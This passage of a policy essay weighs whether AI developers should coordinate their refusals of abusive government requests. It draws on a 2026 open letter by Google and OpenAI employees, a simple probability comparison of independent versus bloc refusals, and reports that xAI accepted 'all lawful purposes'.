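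A united industry might also resist an abusive government better than a divided one. In February 2026, more than 200 employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's limits on military use. According to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), they wrote that the Pentagon was "trying to divide each company with fear that the other will give in", and that this would work only if the companies didn't know one another's positions. Fortune (2026) reported in March that the letter had nearly 900 signatures.

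Coordination can make it more likely that every developer refuses an abusive request. If each of four developers has a 50% chance of refusing, all four will refuse only 6.25% of the time when they decide independently, but 50% of the time when they decide as a bloc. But the same unity would also let them block legitimate requests. It could also help an abusive government, since officials who won over the bloc's leader would gain every company's cooperation at once.

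Developers could avoid some of these problems by each publishing the uses it will refuse and deciding on its own whether to keep to that list. Each would then know where the others stood, as the letter's signatories wanted, without letting a group decide for it. But a refusal doesn't prevent a use if another capable developer agrees to supply it. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) reports that xAI had already agreed to "all lawful purposes" by the time Altman told staff that OpenAI would keep Anthropic's limits, although Grok was not seen as a full replacement for Claude.
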